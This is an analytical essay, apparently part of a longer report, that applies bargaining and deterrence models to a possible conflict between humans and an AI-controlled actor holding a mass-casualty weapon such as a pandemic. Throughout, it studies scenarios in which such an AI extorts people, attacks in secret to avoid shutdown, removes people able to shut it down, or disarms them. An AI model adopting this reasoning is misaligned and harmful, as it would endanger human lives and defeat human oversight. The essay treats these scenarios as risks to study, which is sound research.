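Critical risk applies to a party that weighs its gains and losses consistently. To test how language models behave, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model it was an accident, so every move carried some risk of accidental escalation. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

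GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit. It seemed passive when it could wait, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time and lose. The formula predicts this if a deadline makes giving way worse. But the models were playing the role of human leaders whose countries had populations to lose, and the models themselves had nothing at stake. The games therefore can't show how a system would behave if it knew that a pandemic would not harm it.

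A model's level of resolve may also not be fixed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what nuclear-armed states should do in 76 escalation scenarios, with five options for each. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. But when the researchers asked the same question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts.

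In some versions of the scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added one sentence describing a threat to the state's survival and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. If the models had followed the critical-risk formula, the first sentence should have made them all less willing to give way. The share of nuclear responses rose for only three of the eight models, and because the two sentences always appeared together, their separate effects can't be determined from these results.

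Such inconsistency could be a source of chance in a crisis. McDermott and a colleague attribute some of the chance in crises between human leaders to differences in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. A language model might be unpredictable simply because it answers the same question differently each time. A government that had seen a model back down once could not safely infer the model's critical risk from that. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments and may behave more consistently, but that would not necessarily make them more cautious.

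### Whether complying would make people safer

A government's critical risk also depends on how far it trusts the threat's implied promise that complying will prevent an attack. Let a be the chance that the actor attacks even after the government complies. Complying is then worth (1 − a)S + aD. With the original human values, W = 1, S = 0 and D = −9, the government's critical risk becomes 0.1 + 0.9a. If it thinks there is an even chance of an attack after it complies, it will stand firm at any risk below 55%. If it is certain of an attack even after it complies, its critical risk is 100%.

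Pauly argues that threats often fail because their targets do not trust the promise to hold back if they comply. By various counts, American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, a poor record for such a powerful country. He calls this problem the assurance dilemma, because steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise less believable. In the 1990s, for example, Iraqi leaders concluded that the United States would not lift sanctions however much they complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them.

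*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also argues that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Its evidence is a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. An AI-controlled actor making its first threat of mass killing might have no record that could reassure anyone.

The dilemma would be especially severe for an AI-controlled actor. To make its threat believable, it would want to show that it could manage without people. But the same evidence would weaken its promise to spare them if they complied, because it would show that the actor had no practical need to keep them alive.

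The table uses illustrative values to compare three actors. None of them cares about human deaths as such, but they differ in how a mass killing would affect their other aims.

| | Needs people | Neither needs people nor gains from their absence | Gains from their absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the disaster to the actor (D) | −4 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Actor's critical risk | 20% | 80% | Stands firm at any risk |
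| Chance of attack after people comply (a) | 5% | 20% | 90% |
| Government's critical risk | 14.5% | 28% | 91% |

An actor that needs people would destroy its own workforce by carrying out the threat, so the government has good reason to trust the actor's promise and some reason to doubt its threat. The two sides' critical risks, meaning the highest chance of disaster each will accept before giving way, are close enough that a small change in the stakes could decide which of them gives way. But the promise is reliable only while the actor still needs people.

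The actor that neither needs people nor gains from their absence is the most effective blackmailer of the three, because it loses little by threatening an attack and the government has a fair chance of avoiding one by complying. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, from a website about risks of extreme suffering, describes a similar imbalance that favours extortion, in which a threat hurts its target much more than the threatener.

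This actor's promise to spare people who comply is still fragile. The actor has almost no reason to attack them, but it also has little reason not to, so a minor motive might be enough. Pauly gives the example of Henry Kissinger, who in 1975 wanted air strikes on Cambodia even after it had agreed to release the crew of a captured American ship, partly to discourage others from taking hostages. The actor might also be unable to keep its promise. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison in North America, but some of his Native allies attacked the retreating column. If several AI systems had weapons, one might make a promise that another broke.

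An actor that gains from people's absence isn't really offering a bargain. It might want the land and energy that people use, or want to remove the only group able to shut it down. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists as one condition of extortion that carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than not doing so, but this actor would be better off. It might still negotiate to gain time, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. Concessions would then help it prepare the attack they were meant to prevent.

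A government might not know which of these actors it was facing. All of them would promise to spare people who complied, and Shulman noted that people would find such promises hard to check. Suppose the government knows that the actor doesn't need people, but thinks there is an even chance that it would gain from their absence. The chance of an attack after compliance is then 55%, and the government's critical risk is about 60%, more than twice what it would be if it knew that the actor had nothing to gain. An actor that meant to keep its promise would benefit from proving it. One way would be to keep relying on people for something it couldn't quickly replace, but that would weaken its threat.

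Shulman suggested another way to make surrender attractive. If AI systems had a weapon they could protect people from, they could save those who surrendered while everyone else died. Others wouldn't have to take the promise on trust, because they could see the survivors. The offer would be weaker if people had their own defences. People also couldn't tell from the survivors whether the AI systems would keep their promise once they no longer wanted others to surrender.

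## Bargaining when only one side pays for war

Wars harm everyone who fights them, and yet they keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as a puzzle because two governments that can both see roughly how a war would end could agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not reach a settlement they both preferred to fighting, and not only that a government expected to gain from the war.

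This reasoning gives some hope that AI systems and people would settle their disputes peacefully. But the sides in a dispute settle to avoid the damage of war, and an AI-controlled actor might suffer very little of it.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that an AI-controlled actor and a human side both want something they could divide in any proportion, such as land or electricity. If they fight, the actor wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise the humans keep all of it. Whatever the outcome, the actor loses c_A by fighting and the humans lose c_H, both measured as shares of what they are disputing. On average, the actor would get p − c_A from a war, so it will reject any smaller share. The humans would get 1 − p − c_H, so they will not let the actor have more than p + c_H. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to a war. The width of this bargaining range is c_A +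 c_H, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Each could instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

Because the costs are measured as shares of the prize, the same loss is a smaller cost when the prize is larger. Losing hardware worth 20 units is a cost of 0.2 in a dispute over 100 units, but only 0.02 in a dispute over 1,000. An actor that wanted control of a whole country would have less reason to worry about a few ruined data centres than one that wanted a single power station.

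The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon thought they usually could, if necessary by adding money or other issues to the deal. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. The model also assumes that both sides will keep their word, but an actor that is growing stronger may have little reason to do so.

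### An actor with no cost of fighting

The table shows how the range changes with the costs when p is 0.5. The figures are illustrative. The last column gives the human share if the two sides settle in the middle of the range.

| | c_A | c_H | Actor's share in a settlement | Human share at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War hurts both sides equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| War costs the actor nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 |
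| The actor also has a mass-casualty weapon | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The actor gains from the fighting itself | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.15 |
| The actor gains more than humans lose | −0.5 | 0.4 | No settlement | – |

An actor's c_A is zero only if it is indifferent, independent and safe from retaliation as well as immune. Such an actor will no longer accept 0.3, because a war would give it 0.5 on average at no cost. Humans will still concede at most 0.7. A mass-casualty weapon that doubles the human cost of war raises that limit to 0.9.

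In either case, the actor can still get more than 0.5 by negotiating, because humans would rather concede that much than go to war. Immunity therefore worsens the terms that humans can expect, but it does not give the actor a reason to fight.

War becomes rational if the actor gains more from the fighting than humans lose. This gain must be separate from the prize, because p already accounts for the chance of winning the prize. Mass deaths might, for example, free up energy that was not part of the dispute, or remove people who could have shut the actor down later. In the last row of the table, the actor would settle only for the whole prize and humans would concede at most 0.9, so no deal is acceptable to both.

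A settlement can also fail because the actor demands more than the disputed stake is worth. Suppose the stake is worth 1, p is 0.9, and the fighting itself is worth 0.2 to the actor. The actor will then demand 1.1. If fighting would do 0.3 of damage to humans, they would rather concede 1.1 than fight, but the stake is worth only 1. They could add something from outside the dispute, unless the dispute was already about everything they had.

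These results assume that neither side likes gambling. Fearon compared a leader who does to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many such leaders have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI system might have less familiar goals. If an actor with no cost of fighting values a share x at x², half the prize is worth a quarter as much to it as the whole. It would then refuse any certain share below 0.71, because it would prefer to fight for an even chance of everything. Humans with a c_H of 0.2 would offer at most 0.7, so the two would fight. An actor with the opposite attitude, which valued a share x at √x, would accept as little as 0.25. The prospects for peace therefore depend considerably on whether the actor needs everything to achieve its goals or can mostly achieve them with a modest share.

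Models without bargaining give much bleaker results. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), people choose whether to trust an AI system or pre-empt it, the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight, and neither can offer the other anything. If the system does at least as well by confronting people as by staying peaceful, no peaceful equilibrium exists, meaning at least one side would always do better by abandoning peace. In Fearon's model, people facing the same system could offer it a larger share.

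Goldstein uses a version of the bargaining model in which war destroys the same proportion of the prize whoever wins. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the prize, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and the range of settlements both prefer to war runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If war destroys 60%, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. The midpoint stays at 0.5 because a more destructive war is equally bad for both. If a victorious AI would get the prize intact, while victorious humans would recover only 40% of its value, the range for the AI's share runs from 0.5 to 0.8, because the destruction weakens only the humans' bargaining position.

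The assumption of equal destruction fits a bombing war, which wrecks power stations for whoever owns them afterwards. It fits a pandemic less well, because a winner that needed no human workers could still use the power stations. It also implies that war does no further harm to a side certain to lose, since that side would not have received any of the prize that war destroyed. But people would die in a pandemic whether or not their side won, so a separate c_H describes their position better.

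### Misjudging the other side

Even if a settlement is always available, the two sides may fail to reach it, for example because they disagree about who would win. In the $100 example, two people who both felt sure of winning would each value a fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both.

A settlement is possible only if the actor's estimate of p exceeds the humans' estimate by less than c_A + c_H. If both costs are 0.2, the estimates can differ by up to 0.4, but if the actor loses nothing in war, so that c_A is zero, they can differ by only 0.2. For example, if the actor puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put it at 0.4, then with both costs at 0.2 the actor will accept as little as 0.5 and humans will concede up to 0.6. If the actor has no costs, it will accept no less than 0.7, and the two sides will fight even though neither benefits from fighting itself. A mass-casualty weapon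 that raised c_H to 0.4 would make a settlement possible again, but only because humans would then concede up to 0.8.

Goldstein argues that AI systems and people are unusually likely to misjudge each other's strength. Neither side would have an earlier war of this kind to learn from, and the fighting might be mostly digital, which has few precedents. Tests of AI systems often report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, and there is no obvious way to turn that score into a chance of winning a war. People would struggle to predict how well weapons designed against people would work against machines, or how much AI systems' much faster decisions would matter. They also have limited insight into how AI systems plan, and a system may behave differently in a new situation than it did in tests.

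All of this makes the outcome hard to predict, but two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently. People who think AI systems will always obey may feel certain of winning. And because people know so little about what AI systems can do, a bluff may have more effect than between two human armies.

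Fearon's strict definition of rationality excludes the first two of these. Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Goldstein's point about different ways of analysing evidence may still be true of real AI systems and governments, but a war caused by those differences would result from the limits of their reasoning. Bluffing, by contrast, could cause a war even if both sides reasoned perfectly.

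Humans could be misled about the actor's costs as well as its strength. Suppose p is 0.5, c_H is 0.2 and humans can make a single offer. An actor with a cost of 0.2 would accept 0.3, while one with no cost would insist on 0.5. Offering 0.5 guarantees peace and leaves humans with 0.5. Offering 0.3 leaves them with 0.7 if the actor accepts, but 0.3 on average if it fights. The lower offer gives humans a better expected outcome whenever they think it less than 50% likely that the actor has no costs.

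Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain war, since governments could tell each other what they know. But they also have reasons to lie. An actor with a war cost of 0.2 would gain by claiming a cost of zero, just as it would in a crisis, so people could not take even an honest actor at its word.

### Leaders who do not bear the costs

Human leaders have often fought wars that harmed mainly other people. Fearon left such leaders out of his model, although he thought them very important in practice. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) builds its model around them. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country as a whole would. Two such leaders can always avoid war if one country can pay the other and the recipient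 keeps its promise of peace.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, a country that fights gains 20 and loses 30, including the cost of war, so an unbiased leader prefers peace and will pay up to 10 to keep it. A leader with a bias of 3 counts gains at three times their value, so the gain of 20 counts as 60 and the leader wants to attack. A payment of 10 counts as 30, which is just enough to prevent the war. The biased leader gets money without fighting, much as an actor with no war costs gets a better settlement in Fearon's model. If both leaders have a bias of 3, they go to war.

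With the same figures, a leader with a bias of 4 would want at least 12.5, which is more than an unbiased neighbour would pay. One sufficiently biased leader is thus enough to cause a war, because such a leader gives little weight to the 40 that the country would lose in a defeat. An actor with a c_A of zero does not have this effect. It ignores only the 10 that war costs and still counts a defeat as a loss. Its average gain and average loss are both 20, so it has nothing to gain by attacking. An AI system would be closer to the very biased leader if a government instructed it to win as much as possible but did not instruct it to protect what the country already had.

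A country's citizens may prefer a leader biased toward war, since such a leader can extract payments from other countries. Jackson and Morelli found that each country would like to be the only one with a hawk in charge. For the same reason, a government might want to put an AI system that ignored casualties in charge of its crisis decisions. If its rival did the same, neither would pay the other to avoid war. Countries in the model can avoid this outcome when they know what a war would be worth, but when the spoils are uncertain, a country may knowingly choose a degree of bias that leads to war some of the time.

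There is evidence that what politicians personally stand to lose affects their decisions. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of the United States Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age. An earlier version of the study covered 9,210 children of 3,693 legislators in office during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. Having a draft-age son made legislators 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to serve.

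Chance largely determines whether a child is a boy or a girl, so differences in ideology are unlikely to explain this result. But voting for conscription is not the same as starting a war, and an effect of 7 to 11 points means that most votes would have been the same whether legislators had sons or daughters. Legislators with daughters also still faced some consequences of war, because they answered to voters and their country could lose. The study therefore supports the general idea that people are more willing to fight when others suffer the consequences, but it doesn't show how a decision-maker who faced no consequences would behave.

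### What people could still bargain for

In his model, Fearon compares a settlement with war. Mohseni compares it with life before AI, and shows that a peaceful agreement both sides accept could still leave people worse off. People will accept any agreement that is better than their disagreement point, which is what they would have without one. If the AI can harm them, that may be much less than they had before the AI existed.

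In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. A human share of x gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach the same payoff with a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, they need a share of 0.2.

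The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of the payoff they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of its full output to conflict. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only to keep their help, which is worth 1 − θ of its full output, or to avoid the damage they could do, which is γ, so it will never leave them more than 1 − θ + γ of that output.

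If people need 0.2 and cannot damage the AI, then with θ at 0.5 the AI might leave them as much as 0.5, which is more than enough. With θ at 0.9, it would leave them at most 0.1, for a payoff of about 0.39. At full independence, it would leave them nothing unless they could damage it. They could then stay above their pre-AI baseline only if γ was greater than 0.2, meaning that a conflict would have to reduce the AI's output by more than a fifth.

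Fearon's model gives the same limit for an actor that is certain to win (p = 1). The actor will accept no less than 1 − c_A, so people can keep at most c_A, the loss they can impose on it by fighting.

Even a γ of 0.3 would make a good settlement possible but not certain. An AI with all the bargaining power would give people no more than their disagreement point, and a mass-casualty weapon could make that very low. If δ was 0.8, people would accept a payoff of about 0.13, which the AI could provide with less than 3% of the resources when s is 5. This relationship would also give the AI a reason to disarm people. Mohseni does not count it as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both parties, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

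Human leverage shrinks if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do. If people can destroy 30 units of output, γ is 0.3 when the AI produces 100 units but only 0.03 when it produces 1,000. This might still be enough if AI had also made human resources ten times more productive, since s would then be 50 and people would need a share of only 0.02. The outcome depends on whether the AI's output or human productivity grows faster, and Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that human leverage will decline as AI becomes more capable.

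Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the winning supplier gets no more than its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls the AI's essential inputs and stays above its baseline until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else already needs the AI to care about them when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the elite has more bargaining power and less to lose in a conflict, but both assumptions are plausible for people who own chip factories.

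Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them, which Mohseni calls its alignment, α. An AI with an α of 0 cares only about its own goal, and one with an α of 1 cares only about the human payoff. The model gives the α needed to keep people above their baseline when the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. If s is 5 and the AI can get 1 unit of output from all the resources, α must exceed about 0.35. This threshold rises to 0.84 if the AI can get 10 units, and to 0.98 if it can get 100. The exact thresholds depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but the trend towards 1 does not.

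### Whether the AI would want what people have

The required alignment approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable, by which Mohseni means that the value the AI gets from additional resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could always use another power station, and the more efficiently it turned resources into paperclips, the more it would sacrifice by leaving one for people. An AI with a fixed target could stop once it reached that target.

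Mohseni tested how much this premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 parameter combinations, all with γ set to zero. People needed an α of at least 0.9 in about 42% of cases when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and in none when it did not. Exchange alone kept people above their baseline in 37% of cases under both assumptions. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

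Many open-ended goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so there is reason to expect AI systems to want them. It is much less clear whether the value of extra resources would keep rising without limit. Mohseni accepts that this premise could be false, and that the required alignment would also stay well below 1 if human productivity kept pace with AI capability.

Barnett is more optimistic in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), a post that argues for giving AI systems legal rights. Barnett argues that in the near future, an AI system that released a pandemic would damage an economy it relied on, and survivors would retaliate. Later, when AI systems no longer needed human labour, they could harm people more easily but would have less reason to. Barnett compares people in that world to today's hunter-gatherers, whom almost nobody fights, since they don't run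 the world's major governments. If they did, someone who disagreed with them might have a reason to fight them.

This argument works well against one motive for attack, removing an obstacle, but less well against an actor that wants land or energy. Hunter-gatherers were no threat to farmers either, but still lost most of their land to them. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people might be like the wild animals that die when someone clears a forest, and replies that people can negotiate, trade and perhaps enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also protect weaker agents because they expect later AI systems to be stronger than they are. These replies give AI systems some reason to include people in their institutions, but they do not show how large a share people would receive.

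Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's case. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, δ is zero and people keep their baseline. But δ can be greater than zero without a war, because an AI that outbids people for land, food and energy also leaves them with less. And if people want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, it has to accept interference with its goals, which requires some alignment even if those goals are easily satisfied.

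*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) offers a different reason for restraint. A selfish AI might hold back because people could move to a rival that took less from them, or because it would collect more over time from a productive population than from a ruined one. Even an AI that planned to move on might pay people in advance, since it cannot steal goods they have not yet made. In all three cases, a mass-casualty weapon would destroy the AI's source of income. But the argument assumes that people produce something the AI wants. In Mohseni's model, competition between AI systems raises the human share to at most 1 − θ, which falls to zero when people have nothing useful to offer.

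Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, objected that a peaceful bargain could be extortion. "AIs don't get sick", so an AI system might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer that deal to a pandemic, but the same system or another one could return five minutes later with a much larger demand. As war became less risky for AI systems, the deals would get worse for people, until they had almost nothing left to bargain with. The same result follows from Fearon's formula, in which the most people can keep is 1 − p + c_A. If c_A is zero, that share is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99.

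Barnett replied that AI would create so much new wealth that even extortion would probably leave people better off than if AI had never existed, but acknowledged that this needed a fuller defence. In Mohseni's terms, new wealth reduces the share that people need but gives an indifferent AI no reason to let them have it. If s rose to 200, people would need a share of only 0.005, and they might secure that much if they could still do the AI a little damage. If they could do no damage, they would have to rely on the AI's goodwill or on its not wanting what they had.

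Byrnes also pointed out that an AI system might benefit from secretly starting a pandemic but be unable to threaten one openly, perhaps because the threat would expose the system and lead people to shut it down. It could then attack even with a 40% chance of getting caught. There might be a settlement that both sides would prefer, but people cannot offer concessions to an opponent they do not know about.

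## First strikes and preventive attacks

In the bargaining model so far, each side's chance of winning has not depended on who starts the war. But surprise can change those odds. An AI-controlled actor that attacked first might knock out communications before anyone could respond, and people who attacked first might shut down its data centres before it could copy itself elsewhere. The two sides may then fight even if they agree about each other's strength, because each fears the other will attack first.

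### When moving first helps

Let p_f be the actor's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p_s its chance if humans do. Suppose the two sides agree that the actor will have a share x of whatever they are disputing. If the actor broke the agreement and struck first, it would get p_f − c_A on average, so it keeps the peace only if x is at least that large. Humans would get 1 − p_s − c_H by striking first, so they keep the peace only if x is no more than p_s + c_H. Some value of x satisfies both sides only if

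p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_H

The advantage of moving first, in other words, must be no greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Suppose an AI actor has a 0.7 chance of winning a war if it strikes first (p_f) and a 0.4 chance if humans strike first (p_s). If war would inflict losses on each side equal to 0.2 of the value in dispute, the actor needs at least 0.5 of that value to prefer peace and humans will concede up to 0.6, so any share in between is stable. If the actor would suffer no losses, it needs at least 0.7, but humans will still concede no more than 0.6, so no agreement is stable. When striking first gives no advantage, an actor that would suffer no losses gets better terms, but a stable agreement is still possible.

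If each side were equally likely to strike first, the AI actor would end up with 0.55 on average and humans with 0.25, so both would prefer to divide the prize 0.65 to 0.35. But each could get more than its share by striking first, 0.7 for the actor or 0.4 for humans, and neither can prove that it won't.

In this condition, c_H is what humans would lose in a war they started, which depends on what the actor could still do after the human strike. Suppose the actor has a mass-casualty weapon. Then c_H might be 0.4 if the weapon would survive the strike, but only 0.1 if the strike would destroy most of it. The table compares these cases, again with invented figures.

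| | c_A | c_H if humans strike first | Least the actor will accept | Most humans will concede | Stable division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War hurts both sides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| War costs the actor nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| The actor's weapon would survive | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| A human strike would destroy most of the weapon | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | None |

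If the actor's weapon would survive a first strike, stability returns, but on terms that favor the actor and leave humans with 0.2 to 0.3 of the prize. Humans have reason to attack a vulnerable weapon, because they can expect 0.5 from striking first and at most 0.3 from any agreement the actor would keep. The most dangerous period may therefore be after the actor has acquired the weapon but before it has hidden or dispersed it.

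Even the stable case is fragile. Suppose the actor gets 0.75 and humans get 0.25. Humans would get 0.2 by striking first but −0.1 if the actor struck first, since they would have a 0.3 chance of winning and would lose 0.4 in the fighting. They therefore do better by striking first if they think the chance of an attack is above one-seventh, or about 14%. The actor would get 0.7 by striking first and 0.4 if humans did, so its threshold is also one-seventh. For peace to hold, each side has to believe that the other is unlikely to attack, and that the other believes the same about it. Human leaders may not do this arithmetic. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, traced their likely reasons for striking first more to desperation and fatalism than to calculation.

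### The missile-defence debate

During the Cold War, many strategists worried about one superpower making itself safe from attack. NIPP (2025), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours missile defence, describes their argument, which it opposes. If the United States could protect itself from a large nuclear attack, its adversaries might build more missiles. In a crisis they might also strike first, fearing that a protected United States would feel confident enough to start a nuclear war. By this reasoning, leaving American cities vulnerable reassured the other side. Critics of civil defence argued similarly against shelters, saying that a government that expected its people to survive retaliation might be more willing to risk it.

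An AI system's immunity to disease resembles a missile defence, except that nobody decided to build it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences to very small numbers, but no treaty could make an AI system vulnerable to disease.

President Reagan revived the debate in 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a nationwide missile defence. Some supporters said it would make the nuclear balance more stable, and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, set out to test this claim quantitatively. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. They considered this a more demanding test than deterrence. A deterred government prefers peace to attacking, but in a crisis it may no longer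 expect peace and may weigh striking first against waiting to be hit.

Kent explains how he measured this in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. For each side, the cost of a nuclear war is

C = D_own + λ(1 − D_other)

where D_own is the fraction of what it values that the war destroys, D_other is the fraction of what the enemy values that the war destroys, and λ says how much it minds leaving the enemy undamaged. Kent set λ at 0.3. If each side lost 70%, the cost to each would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The stability index divides each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios:

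Index = (C_first/C_second for the United States) × (C_first/C_second for the Soviet Union)

An index of 1 means neither side can reduce its losses by striking first. The index falls to 0 if either side could avoid all losses that way.

Kent's main finding was that partial defences were the dangerous ones. In one of his examples, each superpower can intercept 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union attacks American missile silos with 5,000 warheads, and 1,200 get through. The United States has 3,800 warheads left to retaliate with, and Soviet defences can stop all of them. If the United States struck first, Soviet defences would stop all 1,500 of its silo-destroying warheads, and 3,200 of the 7,000 Soviet warheads sent in reply would reach their targets. The Soviet Union could therefore escape a missile attack, but only by striking first, a situation Kent called conditional survival.

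On a chart of the index for different levels of defence, Kent called the middle a sinkhole of instability. After he presented the chart to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the official put a finger near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be."

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode first-strike stability. They said a limited system might stop accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without eroding stability, but the planned first phase of the American system seemed to exceed that level.

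Reagan's supporters argued for defences on the grounds that mutual vulnerability made American survival depend on Soviet self-restraint. They preferred to rely on something the United States controlled. NIPP (2022) argues that adversaries now plan to keep the United States out of regional wars by threatening its territory with missiles, so the old belief that defences undermine stability should be reconsidered. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, contends that mutual vulnerability no longer applies with three major nuclear powers, because any two could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third.

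The first of these replies is stronger against an AI-controlled actor than it was against the Soviet Union, because the Soviet government had a strong reason for self-restraint and an immune, indifferent actor might not. But human defences could still be destabilising. If they protected people from the actor's retaliation, they could lower c_H from 0.4 to 0.1, which would tempt humans to strike first, just as a vulnerable weapon did. With c_H at 0.1 and p_s at 0.4, peace would be possible only if the defences also lowered p_f, the actor's chance of winning with a first strike, from 0.7 to 0.5 or less. Defences that kept governments, power grids and armed forces working through an attack would be more likely to do this than defences that only saved lives.

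Kent's results also suggest that a safe opponent does not always make a first strike more likely. The index stayed high when only one superpower had a strong defence, because the other would suffer about as badly whether it struck first or second. The same reasoning applies to an actor that nothing can hurt. If its weapon would destroy 80% of what people value no matter who struck first, neither side would benefit from going first and the index would be 1. If a human first strike would reduce that damage to 20%, the actor's ratio would be 0.06/0.24 and the human ratio 0.5/1.1, so the index would be only 0.11.

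However, an index of 1 would not make people safe, because an actor that gains nothing by going first instead of second might still prefer either to peace. In the stable case, the actor's cost of war is only 0.06, and Kent's formula cannot represent an actor that gains from war, since the lowest possible cost is 0. The threat of retaliation made peace better than war for both superpowers, so it made sense to concentrate on the danger that fear would overcome their preference for peace. An immune actor may not have that preference.

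Kent found that sending submarines to sea in a crisis reduces the enemy's incentive to strike because it makes them harder to destroy, even though it can look like preparation for an attack. Even cheating on an arms treaty could be stabilising, Kent found, if each side knew that the other had extra weapons but not where they were. An AI-controlled actor that dispersed its weapons would likewise reduce the human incentive to strike first, but humans who saw it doing so might not be reassured and might attack before it finished.

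### How large a prize justifies a first strike

Another way to compare a nuclear state with an immune actor is to ask how much each would have to gain before a first strike paid off. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for a nuclear standoff. A state that waits survives, which counts as 0. A state that strikes first pays I to mount the attack. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise it suffers a loss of D from retaliation. It breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the smallest prize worth attacking for is

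V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

This is the deterrence inequality sG < k + qL in another form, where retaliation follows whenever the strike fails. If π is 0.6, I is 10 and D is 500, the threshold V* is (10 + 200)/0.6, or 350, and a state would not attack for a prize of 100. If D is 0, the threshold is 10/0.6, or about 17.

Making the defender's arsenal harder to destroy helps deter both the state and the immune actor, but it deters the state much more. If the chance of a successful first strike fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 350 to 4,600 for the state and from 17 to 100 for the immune actor. A strike would then probably fail, which would expose the state to heavy losses from retaliation but would only waste the immune actor's effort.

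Tan contrasts the nuclear standoff with the paper's main subject, the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. If deploying such a system too early causes a global catastrophe, it harms the developer who waited as much as the one who deployed, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out. When the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying is I/π, the same as for an immune actor considering a first strike, even though the developers can lose everything. With the same figures, they would deploy any system worth more than 17, although deployment has a negative expected value for them until the system is worth 350. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

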